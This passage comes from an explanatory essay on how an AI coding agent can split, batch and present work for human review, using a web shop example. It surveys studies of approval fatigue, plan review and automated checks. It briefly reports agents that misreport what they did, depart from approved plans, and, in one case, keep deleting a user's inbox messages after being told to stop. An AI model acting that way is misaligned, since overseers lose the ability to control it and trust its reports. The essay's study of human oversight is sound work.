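5. Two parts are closest when the reader can see both on the screen at once.
6. Use an order that the reviewer can recognise, and make the groups visible.

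Of the 123 people who answered the survey's question about closeness, 102 preferred related parts next to each other and 14 did not. By these principles, a reviewer should see the code that calculates a charge beside the code that calculates the refund, so she can compare how they round.

The principles summarise what reviewers like, and a later test of whether they help was inconclusive. In the experiment with planted defects in jEdit, Baum and colleagues showed each of the 50 reviewers one of the two larger changes in an order the principles favour and the other in a worse order. The median reviewer found 10.1 defects an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse. The averages were much closer, at 9.9 and 9.1, and none of the three pairs of orders they compared differed significantly. They had calculated beforehand that they needed at least 60 participants. When asked which change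 had been more complicated, 26 people named the one in the worse order and 13 the one in the better order. Using a sensible order takes an agent almost no effort, so it may as well do so, although nobody has shown that this helps reviewers find more defects.

### Dividing the 1,400 lines

For each possible cut in the shop's change, the agent can ask whether the owner might reasonably accept one side and refuse the other, and whether she can judge each side without seeing the other. It should also check that the shop still runs at every step. This leads to four pull requests, in the following order:

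| Pull request | Code | Tests | Total lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renaming | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Calculation of charges and refunds | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| New payment provider | 240 | 150 | 390 |
| Deletion of old customer records | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The renaming gets its own pull request because it would otherwise make the other changes hard to see, and it comes first because the later code uses the new names. The agent shouldn't split the renaming any further. If it renamed a function in one pull request and updated the calls to that function in the next, the shop would be broken until the second was merged.

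The program that checks the renaming must confirm that every use of a name changed along with it. In one of the changes Tao and Kim examined, a developer of the build tool Ant renamed a parameter but didn't update the line that should have stored its value, so the setting no longer had any effect. The tests still passed, and the developer fixed the mistake in a later change.

The owner may want the new provider but refuse the new rounding, which is a reason to separate them. But the refund code belongs to the provider part, and a reviewer can't judge it without knowing how the shop rounds. The agent can solve this by moving the ten or so lines that calculate refunds out of the provider code and putting them with the 20 lines about rounding. The owner then has one small pull request that covers how much the shop charges and refunds. Its tests can include the order with three items, where the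 shop charges 101 cents of tax and refunds 34, 34 and 33.

After this move, the provider code only has to pass on a finished amount. The agent can write the unit into the line that does so:

```
charge(cents = total_cents)
```

A reviewer can now see in one line that both sides use cents. If the agent had written `charge(euros = total_cents)`, the reviewer would see the mistake without opening another file. The name could still be wrong, so the tests should also compare the amount at checkout with the amount that reaches the provider.

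The two changes should be in separate pull requests only if the provider accepts either way of rounding. If its rules require the new way, the owner can't accept the provider without the rounding change, so the agent should put both in one pull request, with the rounding change as its own commit, and quote the rule in the description.

The 200 lines of tests stay with the code they check. If the agent sent the tests first, they would fail because that code would not exist yet. If it sent them later, the owner would have to judge the rounding without the worked example that makes it clear.

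The provider code is 390 lines, the longest part she has to read closely. An agent with a 200-line limit would split it into payments, refunds and failed payments, which all use the same record of whether an order has been paid. Suppose the payment code marks an order as paid before the provider confirms the payment, and the code for failed payments assumes the order is still marked as unpaid. If the payment then failed, the shop would send out goods nobody had paid for, and a reviewer could notice this only by reading both pieces.

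Keeping them together has a drawback, because reviewers tend to find a smaller share of the defects in larger changes. The agent can make the pull request easier to review by arranging it as a series of commits. The first commit adds the record of payments, which the other parts need. The next ones add payments, refunds and failed payments, each with its tests. The last commit makes the new provider the default, so the owner can undo the switch if something goes wrong and keep the rest. The switch doesn't need its own pull request, because it is what she asked for.

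The deletion comes last, in its own pull request. Nothing else in the change needs it, so the owner can refuse it and still have a working shop with a new provider. It also has to wait because refunds through the old provider may still read the customer records that the agent classed as unused. If they do, deleting the records would leave last week's customers unable to get their money back. The agent should list in the description every piece of code that still reads the records, and the owner can leave the pull request open until the return period has passed.

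## How many requests to send: batching and splitting

The shop's change now consists of four pull requests, and the agent has to decide how often to ask the owner for a decision. Batching means putting several units in one request, so the agent could send her one message that lists all four pull requests and lets her accept or refuse each. If she could only accept or refuse all four together, the message would be a bundle, which counts as one unit. Splitting means sending each unit in its own request, which here would be four messages on four occasions. An agent faces the same choice during the work. If it wants to run ten commands, it can show ten approval prompts or one list.

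### What each choice costs

Splitting requests makes the owner and the agent wait for each other. Suppose she checks her messages every two hours, and the agent sends each request only after she has answered the last. Four requests can then take eight hours, while a single batch takes two. Each separate request also interrupts her, and she has to recall why the shop is changing providers and what she has already accepted. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that approving every step used up the time the agent was meant to save, because a new prompt needed a click every few seconds.

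Batching has the opposite problem, since the agent may do a lot of work based on a mistake before anyone sees it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Tasks took an average of 265 seconds when people checked the work only at the end, and 229 seconds, about 14 per cent less, when they also made a few checks along the way. Each check was also 38 per cent quicker, because people had only the latest steps to consider. Nearly all the time saved was in tasks with early errors, which the extra checks shortened by about 29 per cent. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5 per cent longer.

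Zhou and colleagues also simulated the same tasks with anything from one check to a check at every step. Total time followed a U-shape, because the agent redid a lot of work when checks were rare and people spent a lot of time confirming when checks were frequent. The best number of checks depended heavily on the agent's accuracy. In a 16-step task, an agent that got 70 per cent of its steps right needed a check after nearly every step, while one that got 99 per cent right needed only the check at the end. The model measures time and assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check, so it leaves out the possibility that frequent checks make them careless.

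Bundling requests can do harm even when the reviewer is careful. Suppose the new payment provider saves the shop 5,000 euros a year, and deleting the customer records will cost it 1,000 euros in fines. If the owner has to accept or refuse both together, accepting leaves her 4,000 euros better off, so she approves the deletion even though she knows it is a mistake. If she could answer each request separately, she would accept only the new provider and keep the full 5,000 euros.

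### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its approval prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 per cent. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of them, so a high approval rate alone does not prove fatigue, though people often cite it as proof. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they are willing to say no. However, a plan may simply give them more to disagree with than a single command does.

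Planting a dangerous command gives a clearer answer because the right response is known. Anthropic had an outside firm test 1,053 paid testers by replacing one approval prompt in each session with a request to run something clearly dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. About 17 per cent refused when the request came early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more prompts.

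That decline is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Even early in the session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so most of the failure can't be due to a long series of prompts. The testers were working in an environment built for the study, where they had little to lose. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands and has been the default on several of its plans since August 2026.

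A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, according to Anthropic. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's article on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. Fatigue or well-founded trust could explain this behaviour.

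Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests and let them choose several answers. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skim them, and 20.6 per cent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, which probably overstate how careful people are. Most (76.6 per cent) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which suggests that they save their attention for what looks dangerous.

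The study warns against treating repeated approval as evidence of a preference, since people may approve because they are tired or facing a deadline. An agent that stops asking about a kind of command after thirty approvals may be relying on decisions that nobody thought about.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. In 158 of them, someone had suffered confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. The way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code that file contains.

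Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to fatigue, because people would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. That is plausible, but the 80 cases come from reports that people write only when something goes wrong, so they can't show how much danger automatic approval adds. Asking less often would not have been enough for the 31 uninformative prompts, because even someone who sees a single prompt all day can't judge a command whose effects are hidden in another file.

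### When fewer requests did not help

If fatigue were the main problem, people who get fewer requests should make better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

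| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant, for every action | 18 | 40.3% |
| An automated check first, then the participant | 10 | 46.1% |
| The participant's own rules first, then the participant | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The participants with fewer prompts did no better, and those who had written rules did clearly worse. Their rules set each of four kinds of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and 81 per cent of the rules were "ask". They then approved most of the requests. When the assistant wanted to permanently delete an old work timesheet, 17 of the 29 who saw the prompt said yes, compared with 12 of 34 among the people who decided on everything. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

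This is fairly strong evidence that cutting the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people careful. It is weaker evidence about fatigue, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Those who answered all 18 took 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per decision. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, after the random assignment had ended.

Medicine has a longer record of the same problem, because doctors' software interrupts them with warnings and reminders. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined over a million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, sent to 112 clinicians. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 per cent less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of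 reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

The clinicians responded less when many reminders came with one patient and when they had seen the reminders before. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and their responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, so fatigue alone does not explain the pattern. The study compares clinicians with each other rather than testing a change, and ignoring a reminder is often the right decision.

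Other studies do find a decline. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes another, in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance than those who got fewer than 10, and overrode more of their alerts.

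The reminders in the 2017 study usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record, so a visit with five reminders was much like a batch of five questions. An agent may therefore gain little by batching unrelated questions. Removing repeated questions looks more promising. Once the shop's owner has accepted the new rounding, the agent shouldn't ask about it again for every file that uses it. Batching makes sense when the reader will act on the items together. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that doctors would welcome one alert when all the blood tests they had ordered were back.

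### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple formula to work out what would happen if each request made a reviewer less reliable:

```
r = max(0.2, 1 - 0.02 x max(0, load - C))
```

Here r is the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, the load is the number of requests she has received so far, and C is her capacity, the number she can handle before she starts to tire. If C is 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Her probability of catching one is 0.98 at the 26th request, 0.60 at the 45th, and 0.20 from the 65th on.

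Turan applied the formula to 125 actions of the kind a coding agent might take, chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labeled 83 of them dangerous enough to need a person's approval or to be blocked. A language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the others ran without review. Lowering the threshold sends her more of the dangerous actions but also more harmless ones, and both add to her load.

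| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if all are sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending everything means 125 requests, and the reviewer catches only one in five dangerous actions among the last 61. If the agent sends 64 per cent, she gets 80 requests, and her catch rate is that low for only the last 16. The extra dangerous actions she catches because she is less tired outnumber those that now run without review.

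This result comes from a simulation in which no person reviewed any actions. Turan states that it follows directly from the assumption about fatigue. If reliability stayed at 1, sending everything would be best. The formula has no term for rest, so breaks don't restore the reviewer's reliability. It also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session.

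The argument is still useful as a conditional. If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, then past a certain point, asking about one more harmless action lets a dangerous one through. But the 64 per cent figure doesn't apply to ordinary work, because two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous. Where nearly all actions are harmless, the best share to ask about is probably much lower.

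Turan's reviewer gets fewer requests because some actions run without her review. This differs from batching, where a person can still refuse each unit. Skipping her review is only as safe as whatever decides on those actions instead. When Anthropic tried its automated check on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, the check let 17 per cent through.

### The same change in 1, 4, 14 or 56 requests

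People tend to find a larger share of the defects in smaller changes, so smaller requests may help a reviewer, but having more of them may tire her. To see how the two effects combine, suppose the agent divides the shop's 1,400 lines into equal requests. The table's detection rates for a fresh reviewer are invented. The next column is the average of r over all the requests, from Turan's formula with a capacity of 10, and the last column is the product of the two.

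| Requests | Lines in each | Detection rate when fresh (invented) | Average r | Detection rate with fatigue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,400 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 350 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 56 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

With 56 requests, the reviewer is fully reliable for the first ten. Over the next 40 her reliability falls from 0.98 to 0.20, and it stays there for the last six. Her average is 0.62, so she finds about half the defects, fewer than she finds with four requests.

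The best number of requests depends on the reviewer's capacity and on what else she has already answered. If her capacity were 50, 56 requests would be best, and she would find 79 per cent of the defects. If her capacity were 10 and she had already answered 40 other requests that day, she would find 11 per cent with one request, 21 per cent with four, 20 per cent with 14 and 17 per cent with 56. Four would be slightly better than 14, but the agent would do far better to wait until the next morning, assuming she recovers overnight.

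The calculation probably makes the single large request look better than it is, because the formula ignores that reviewing 1,400 lines is more tiring than reviewing 25. In other ways, it overstates the benefit of splitting. It assumes that every defect is visible within one piece, but cutting the shop's code every 25 lines would separate the code that marks an order as paid from the code that handles failed payments. It also assumes that a piece of a large change is as easy to review as a change that was always small. When di Biase and colleagues divided one change into two pull requests, reviewers found no more defects than with the undivided change.

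The example is a reasonable argument against sending either one request or 56. It gives the agent little reason to go from four requests to fourteen, because the 14-percentage-point gain comes entirely from invented rates, and each of the four pull requests has a purpose that the owner can accept or refuse.

### When batching is safe

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem for years because of Dependabot, a program on GitHub that opens a pull request when a software library a project uses has a new version. A busy project can get many of these. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites earlier work by Mirhosseini and Parnin, who found that projects with automated pull requests updated their libraries 1.6 times as often as projects without them, but merged only about a third of the pull requests. In a survey for *Automating Dependency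 Updates in Practice* (2022), 29 developers asked for grouped updates, with the "safe" ones together in one pull request and the "unsafe" ones each in their own, so that they could review the unsafe ones more carefully.

An agent can safely put many items into one request, and even let the owner give one answer for all of them, if the items are alike, reversible and checkable by rule. If they are alike, one judgement applies to them all. If they are reversible, the only harm from a missed mistake is the work of undoing it. If a program can check every item against a rule, nobody has to stay attentive through the whole list. The 900 renamed lines meet all three conditions. Deleting customer records can't be reversed without a backup, and a program can't check whether the shop is allowed to delete them.

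Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that decides when to ask the user mainly by whether an action can be undone. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them together at the end. It interrupts the user during the work only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because reading can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, and users had to step in less. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes were still waiting for the user's review, but the tests did not show whether a person reviewing the batch would have spotted them.

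Being able to undo a change also helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The shop can undo the new rounding in a minute, but if nobody sees that refunds are a cent too high, the error will continue for months.

### Four hundred emails to suppliers

Suppose the shop's agent has written 400 emails telling suppliers how much the shop will pay them and when, and four of the emails are wrong. The owner can't take back an email once it is sent, and a supplier may hold the shop to a wrong amount. Batching the emails is therefore risky, even though all 400 follow one template.

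The agent could ask about each email separately. People who decided on every action in Yan's experiment took eight seconds per action. At that pace, the reviewer would need about 53 minutes. Under Turan's formula, she would find about one of the four errors on average, whether her capacity is 10 or 25, even if she misses nothing before she tires.

Or the agent could send all 400 in one request and suggest that she read a random sample of 20. The probability that the sample includes at least one of the four wrong emails is:

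```
1 - (380/400 x 379/399 x 378/398 x 377/397) = 0.19
```

The first fraction is the probability that the first wrong email is outside the sample, because 380 of the 400 emails are. Each later fraction is the probability that the next wrong email is also outside, given that the earlier ones are. So the owner has a 19 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. She would have to read 64 emails for an even chance and about 210 for a 95 per cent chance, and even then she might find only one of the four.

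Sampling works much better for common errors. If 40 of the emails were wrong, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them 88 per cent of the time. The owner can use a sample to find out whether the template is faulty, but she learns very little from 20 correct emails about whether four others contain a mistake.

A program can compare the address, amount and date in all 400 emails with the shop's accounts. Suppose three of the four wrong emails give an amount that doesn't match. The program finds all three, and the agent corrects them and runs the check again. The program can't find the fourth because its details match the accounts. That email is wrong because it promises to pay a supplier with whom the shop has a legal dispute, which would concede the case.

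To find such cases, the agent can single out every email that differs from the rest in a way that might matter, such as an open dispute, a first payment or an unusually large amount. If there are 12 of these, it can list them at the top of the request, each with the reason it was singled out and its own yes or no. The other 388 can be a single item, with the template, a few examples and a statement of what the program compared. The owner then has 13 decisions to make instead of 400, and the dispute is among the first things she reads. After she approves the emails, the agent can hold them until the next morning in case she remembers something. It can also send 20 first and wait for replies, which would limit the damage from a faulty template, though probably not from a rare error.

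## Reviewing a plan, an action or a finished result

The owner saw the email about the disputed payment only after the agent had written all 400. If the agent had sent her a plan first, she could have told it to leave out every supplier in a dispute with the shop. An agent can ask for a decision before it starts, by listing its planned steps. It can also ask during the work, by showing its next action in an approval prompt, or at the end, by showing the finished result.

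Suppose the agent had sent her this plan before it moved the shop to the new payment provider:

```
1. Rename the payment functions
2. Add code for the new provider
3. Update helpers
4. Delete unused customer records
5. Run the tests and open the pull requests
```

The owner knows that the tax office may ask for old records, so she can cross out step 4 in a few seconds, before the agent has written any code for it. But she can't tell from step 3 that customers will pay different totals. One of the helpers, which are small functions that other code uses, rounds prices. A longer plan might not mention the rounding either, because the agent may not decide how to round until it opens the file containing that helper.

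If she instead approves each action, she can still stop the cleanup script when its prompt appears, but she can't see from the prompt why the agent considers the records unused. The new rounding also appears in a prompt, but only as one edited line among hundreds.

When the reviewer gets the finished result, she can read all 20 lines about rounding and reject them before any customer pays a different price. But if the agent has already tested its script on the live database, the records are gone.

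| What she reviews | What she can see | What she can still change | Deletion of records | New rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | The purpose and order of the steps | Everything, at little cost | Visible, and easy to cross out | Hidden in "update helpers" |
| Action | The exact command or edit | That action and later ones | Visible if she knows what the script does | Visible, but without a reason |
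| Result | All the changes, if she looks in the right places | Whatever can be undone | Too late without a backup | Visible, and easy to reject |

### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the largest experiment on plan review, had 248 people use an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans and the rest could not. In each group, about half could correct or replace each action as the assistant carried out the plan.

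The clearest case of misplaced trust was a currency task in which the assistant had to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. Its plan put both transactions into one step, but the system could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. Roughly 84 per cent of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it to give the correct outcome, and it never did. Of those who could edit it, only 10 to 13 per cent ended up with both transactions. Nobody could add the missing step once the work had started.

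The one-action rule was peculiar to this system, and the plan would have looked fine to anyone used to ordinary to-do lists. The results for the other two flawed plans are also less damning than they appear. He and colleagues counted any trust in a flawed plan as misplaced. But when nobody edited the flawed credit card plan, the assistant still got the right result 72 to 78 per cent of the time, so people who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome.

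Editing also made correct plans worse. For a task about setting alarms, the assistant succeeded in 89 to 95 per cent of cases with its original plan, but in 75 to 82 per cent when people could edit it. So an agent that invites the user to edit its plan should check the new version and point out anything that no longer works.

The assistant often picked an itinerary for a trip to Japan that didn't match the request, even though the plan was correct. When it acted alone, 3 to 6 per cent of people got the right result, compared with 22 to 23 per cent of those who could correct its actions. Reviewing the plan more carefully would not have caught this mistake, because the plan didn't include the itinerary. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time. Current agents make far fewer such errors, but people's tendency to trust a tidy plan may have changed less.

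One possible remedy is to make people question a plan before they accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks. Each task came with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Some participants had to name an assumption behind a step, some had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

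People who named an assumption accepted flawed work less often than those who answered the "what if" question, but neither group differed reliably from people who got no question. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who named an assumption gave less accurate feedback than those who got no question. These mixed results only weakly support Ghosh and colleagues' recommendation to ask about assumptions. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so their preferences are a poor guide to what works.

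An agent could also state its assumptions itself. If step 4 of the shop's plan read "Delete customer records that no code uses, assuming the shop has no other reason to keep them", the owner would see at once that the assumption is false. The experiment did not test this approach, which would work only for assumptions the agent can identify.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines all three kinds of review. The user can edit the agent's plan and must accept it before work begins, the agent asks again before risky actions, and the user can trace how it reached the final answer. In a test on 162 questions, help from a simulated user raised the share of tasks completed from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent. The simulated user was a language model with a human-written plan for solving each question, so the gain shows how much a well-informed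 user could contribute. The test did not measure whether people notice what is wrong with a plan.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched twelve people use the prototype for an hour. Participants often edited plans to add their own preferences, which an agent can't work out by itself. Five complained that plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step. One participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the aquarium's official website, which defeated the purpose, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

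### Actions without their history

Approval prompts have the opposite weakness, because an action that looks harmless can complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, and several steps later asks whether it may send `report.csv` to the auditor. The prompt shows an allowed recipient and an ordinary file name, but not that the file contains the full rows.

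They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
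| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain, because after adjustment the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The statement did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with and without it. Every second request was unsafe, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than users of real agents do.

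The prompt for the cleanup script should include the owner's original request, quoted exactly, and the source of the list of records. The facts should come from a log of what the agent did. Hossain and colleagues build their statement using a program that tracks which files were used to produce others, because an agent that has gone wrong may also describe its own work wrongly.

### Results that look fine

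A finished result contains all the evidence about the work, but the reviewer may have to look for it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked code that agents had finished. They ran tests and looked at what the code produced, but they did not make the check that would have revealed a defect with no visible symptoms. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found many more of the defects in some tasks than in others.

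The owner of the web shop could easily make the same mistake. She might run the tests, which pass because the agent wrote them to match the new rounding. She might also place a trial order for one item, but both rounding methods give the same total for that order. To give her better evidence that she can check without reading code, the agent could run last month's orders through the old and new code and list every total that changed.

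The reviewer also can't assume that the agent's summary of its work is accurate. Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 6,623 complaints about agents from Reddit for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), and 10.3 per cent were about agents that misreported what they had done. One agent said it had updated 15 files when it had updated 14. People post about the failures they notice and find annoying, so the percentage doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work.

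### What approval of a plan covers

More than a hundred contributors from 13 countries helped draw up shared priorities for AI safety research after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. In their guidance on agents, they conclude that people cannot approve every action as agents' chains of actions grow longer, and that approving single actions is already becoming difficult, partly because people tire of giving approvals. They favour combining several tools, including reviewing plans before the work starts, changing proposed actions, flagging irreversible ones and redirecting the agent midway. How closely people supervise should depend on the risk and on whether an action can be undone, and agents that prove reliable should need fewer approvals.

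This is a summary of current practice and expert opinion, and it reports no new experiment. The studies of plan review support combining tools, since people often accept flawed plans and even a correct plan leaves things out. The advice to relax approvals for reliable agents should be applied with some care, because a record of renaming functions correctly a thousand times is little evidence about whether an agent should delete customer records.

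If plan review is to replace most approvals of single actions, the owner and the agent both need to know what her yes allows. Approving a plan should mean accepting certain steps within certain limits, for as long as the facts behind the plan hold. The shop's plan could set this out as follows:

An agent switching payment providers could divide its plan into three steps. It first renames the payment functions, changing only their names. It then adds the new provider beside the old one, and finally makes the new provider the default.

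LIMITS
Use a copy of the customer database, never the live one.
Make no real payments and send no emails.

ASK AGAIN BEFORE
changing what any customer pays or gets back
deleting anything outside the code
adding a step with a different purpose
```

The plan still doesn't mention rounding, because the agent hasn't run into it yet. But when the agent reaches that helper function, it has to ask, because the change falls under "what any customer pays". The owner only has to know which outcomes she cares about to be protected from a rounding problem she didn't foresee.

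Limits are safer if something other than the agent enforces them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a "behavioral envelope", a written specification of what an application's agents may do and where they must pause for a person. Separate software checks the agents' actions against it. The shop can enforce the limit on the live database by not giving the agent the password.

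Mittal and colleagues found that 11.5 per cent of the complaints they collected were about agents departing from a plan. They paraphrase one user as saying, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." The broader group of complaints, about agents that ignore instructions or handle plans badly, fell from 31 to 21 per cent of the total between January 2025 and June 2026. Agents may have become better at following plans, but the share would also fall if people complained more about other things.

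Almost every plan changes once coding starts, so an agent can't ask the owner about every departure from it. A workable test is to ask when a new fact could reasonably have changed the owner's decision about the plan.

| What the agent finds during the work | Ask again? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The renaming affects four more files than expected | No, but mention it in the result | The purpose is the same, and a program checks the names |
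| The new provider's code needs another way of rounding | Yes | Customers will pay different totals |
| The provider's test system is down, and a real one-euro payment would do instead | Yes | The plan rules out real payments |
| The new provider can't refund payments made through the old one | Yes | The owner may have expected to close the old account |

While the agent waits for an answer, it can continue with any work that doesn't depend on that answer. It doesn't need approval for a change that the owner has just requested. Three of the twelve people who used Magentic-UI found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after asking for the change themselves. But if the owner's request forces other changes that she may not expect, the agent should show her those.

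### Asking just before an irreversible step

An agent should ask separately for approval of a step that can't be undone, even if the owner has already approved a plan that includes it. If the step is deleting records, the agent may spend hours reading code after the plan is approved and discover that refunds through the old provider still use some of the records. The owner couldn't have considered this when approving the plan. By the time of the deletion, the agent also knows exactly which records it will delete, while the plan described them only as "unused".

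*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which agents completed consequential actions without pausing for approval, leaving it too late for anyone to intervene. Someone watching each step could in theory have stopped the agent in time, but people delegate work so that they don't have to watch. The agent therefore has to pause for approval before it takes a consequential action.

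Mozannar and colleagues built this kind of pause into Magentic-UI by having developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. The agent must ask before uploading a file, which is labelled always irreversible, but it can scroll without asking. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. Half of the twelve study participants thought the agent needn't ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted it to ask before paying. This fits the principle well, since items can easily be removed from a cart.

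The agent can't always decide whether to ask from the type of action alone, though. With a script, it first has to work out what the code will do.

A request that comes just before the deletion is still an approval prompt, and it can fail like any other if it shows only a command. The agent could put it like this:

```
Delete 4,212 customer records from the live database?

Can it be undone?      No. There is no backup of these records.
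What you asked for:    "Keep anything the tax office may want."
Found since the plan:  380 of the records belong to recent orders.
If you say no:         The new payment provider works without this step.
```

The last line matters because the rest of the work is finished, and the owner may feel that refusing would delay everything. Her approval should apply only to these 4,212 records. If the script would delete 5,000 by the time it runs, the agent has to ask again. Hossain and colleagues' system also checks an action again if its details change after the review.

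The agent can often avoid the problem by making the step reversible. It could back up the records first and test that the backup works, or mark them as inactive and leave them in the database for a year. The owner could then decide what to do with the records when she reviews the rest of the finished work, and a mistake might take her some time to fix but wouldn't lose any data.

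## Keeping the whole visible when the work is divided

A backup protects the shop from one bad decision, but it helps less when every decision is reasonable and only the combined result is bad. A serious objection to dividing an agent's work is that a reviewer can accept each part for good reasons and still end up with a whole she would have refused.

Suppose the owner asks her agent for three things in one week. On Monday she wants a page where staff can download the shop's orders as a spreadsheet. On Wednesday she asks the agent to add customers' names and addresses to the spreadsheet, so the warehouse can print labels. On Friday she asks it to stop requiring a login from computers on the office network, because her staff are tired of typing passwords. The agent sends a small pull request for each, and she accepts all three.

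| After the change on | Who can download the spreadsheet | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Staff who have logged in | Order numbers, dates and totals |
| Wednesday | Staff who have logged in | The same, with customers' names and home addresses |
| Friday | Anyone on the office network | The same as on Wednesday |

The shop lets visitors use the office Wi-Fi, so from Friday on, a courier waiting for a parcel can download every customer's home address. Each pull request does exactly what the owner asked for, but the leak happens only with all three. The courier couldn't open the page without Friday's change, and he would see only order totals if the addresses weren't there.

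When a delocalised defect is inside one change, the agent can put the related lines side by side. Here the requests came on different days and had different purposes, so dividing the work differently would not have helped. It is easier for the owner to compare each new change with the shop as it stands, which includes everything she has accepted, than with every earlier change. Comparing ten changes with one another would mean checking 45 pairs.

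### Early approvals and separate reviewers

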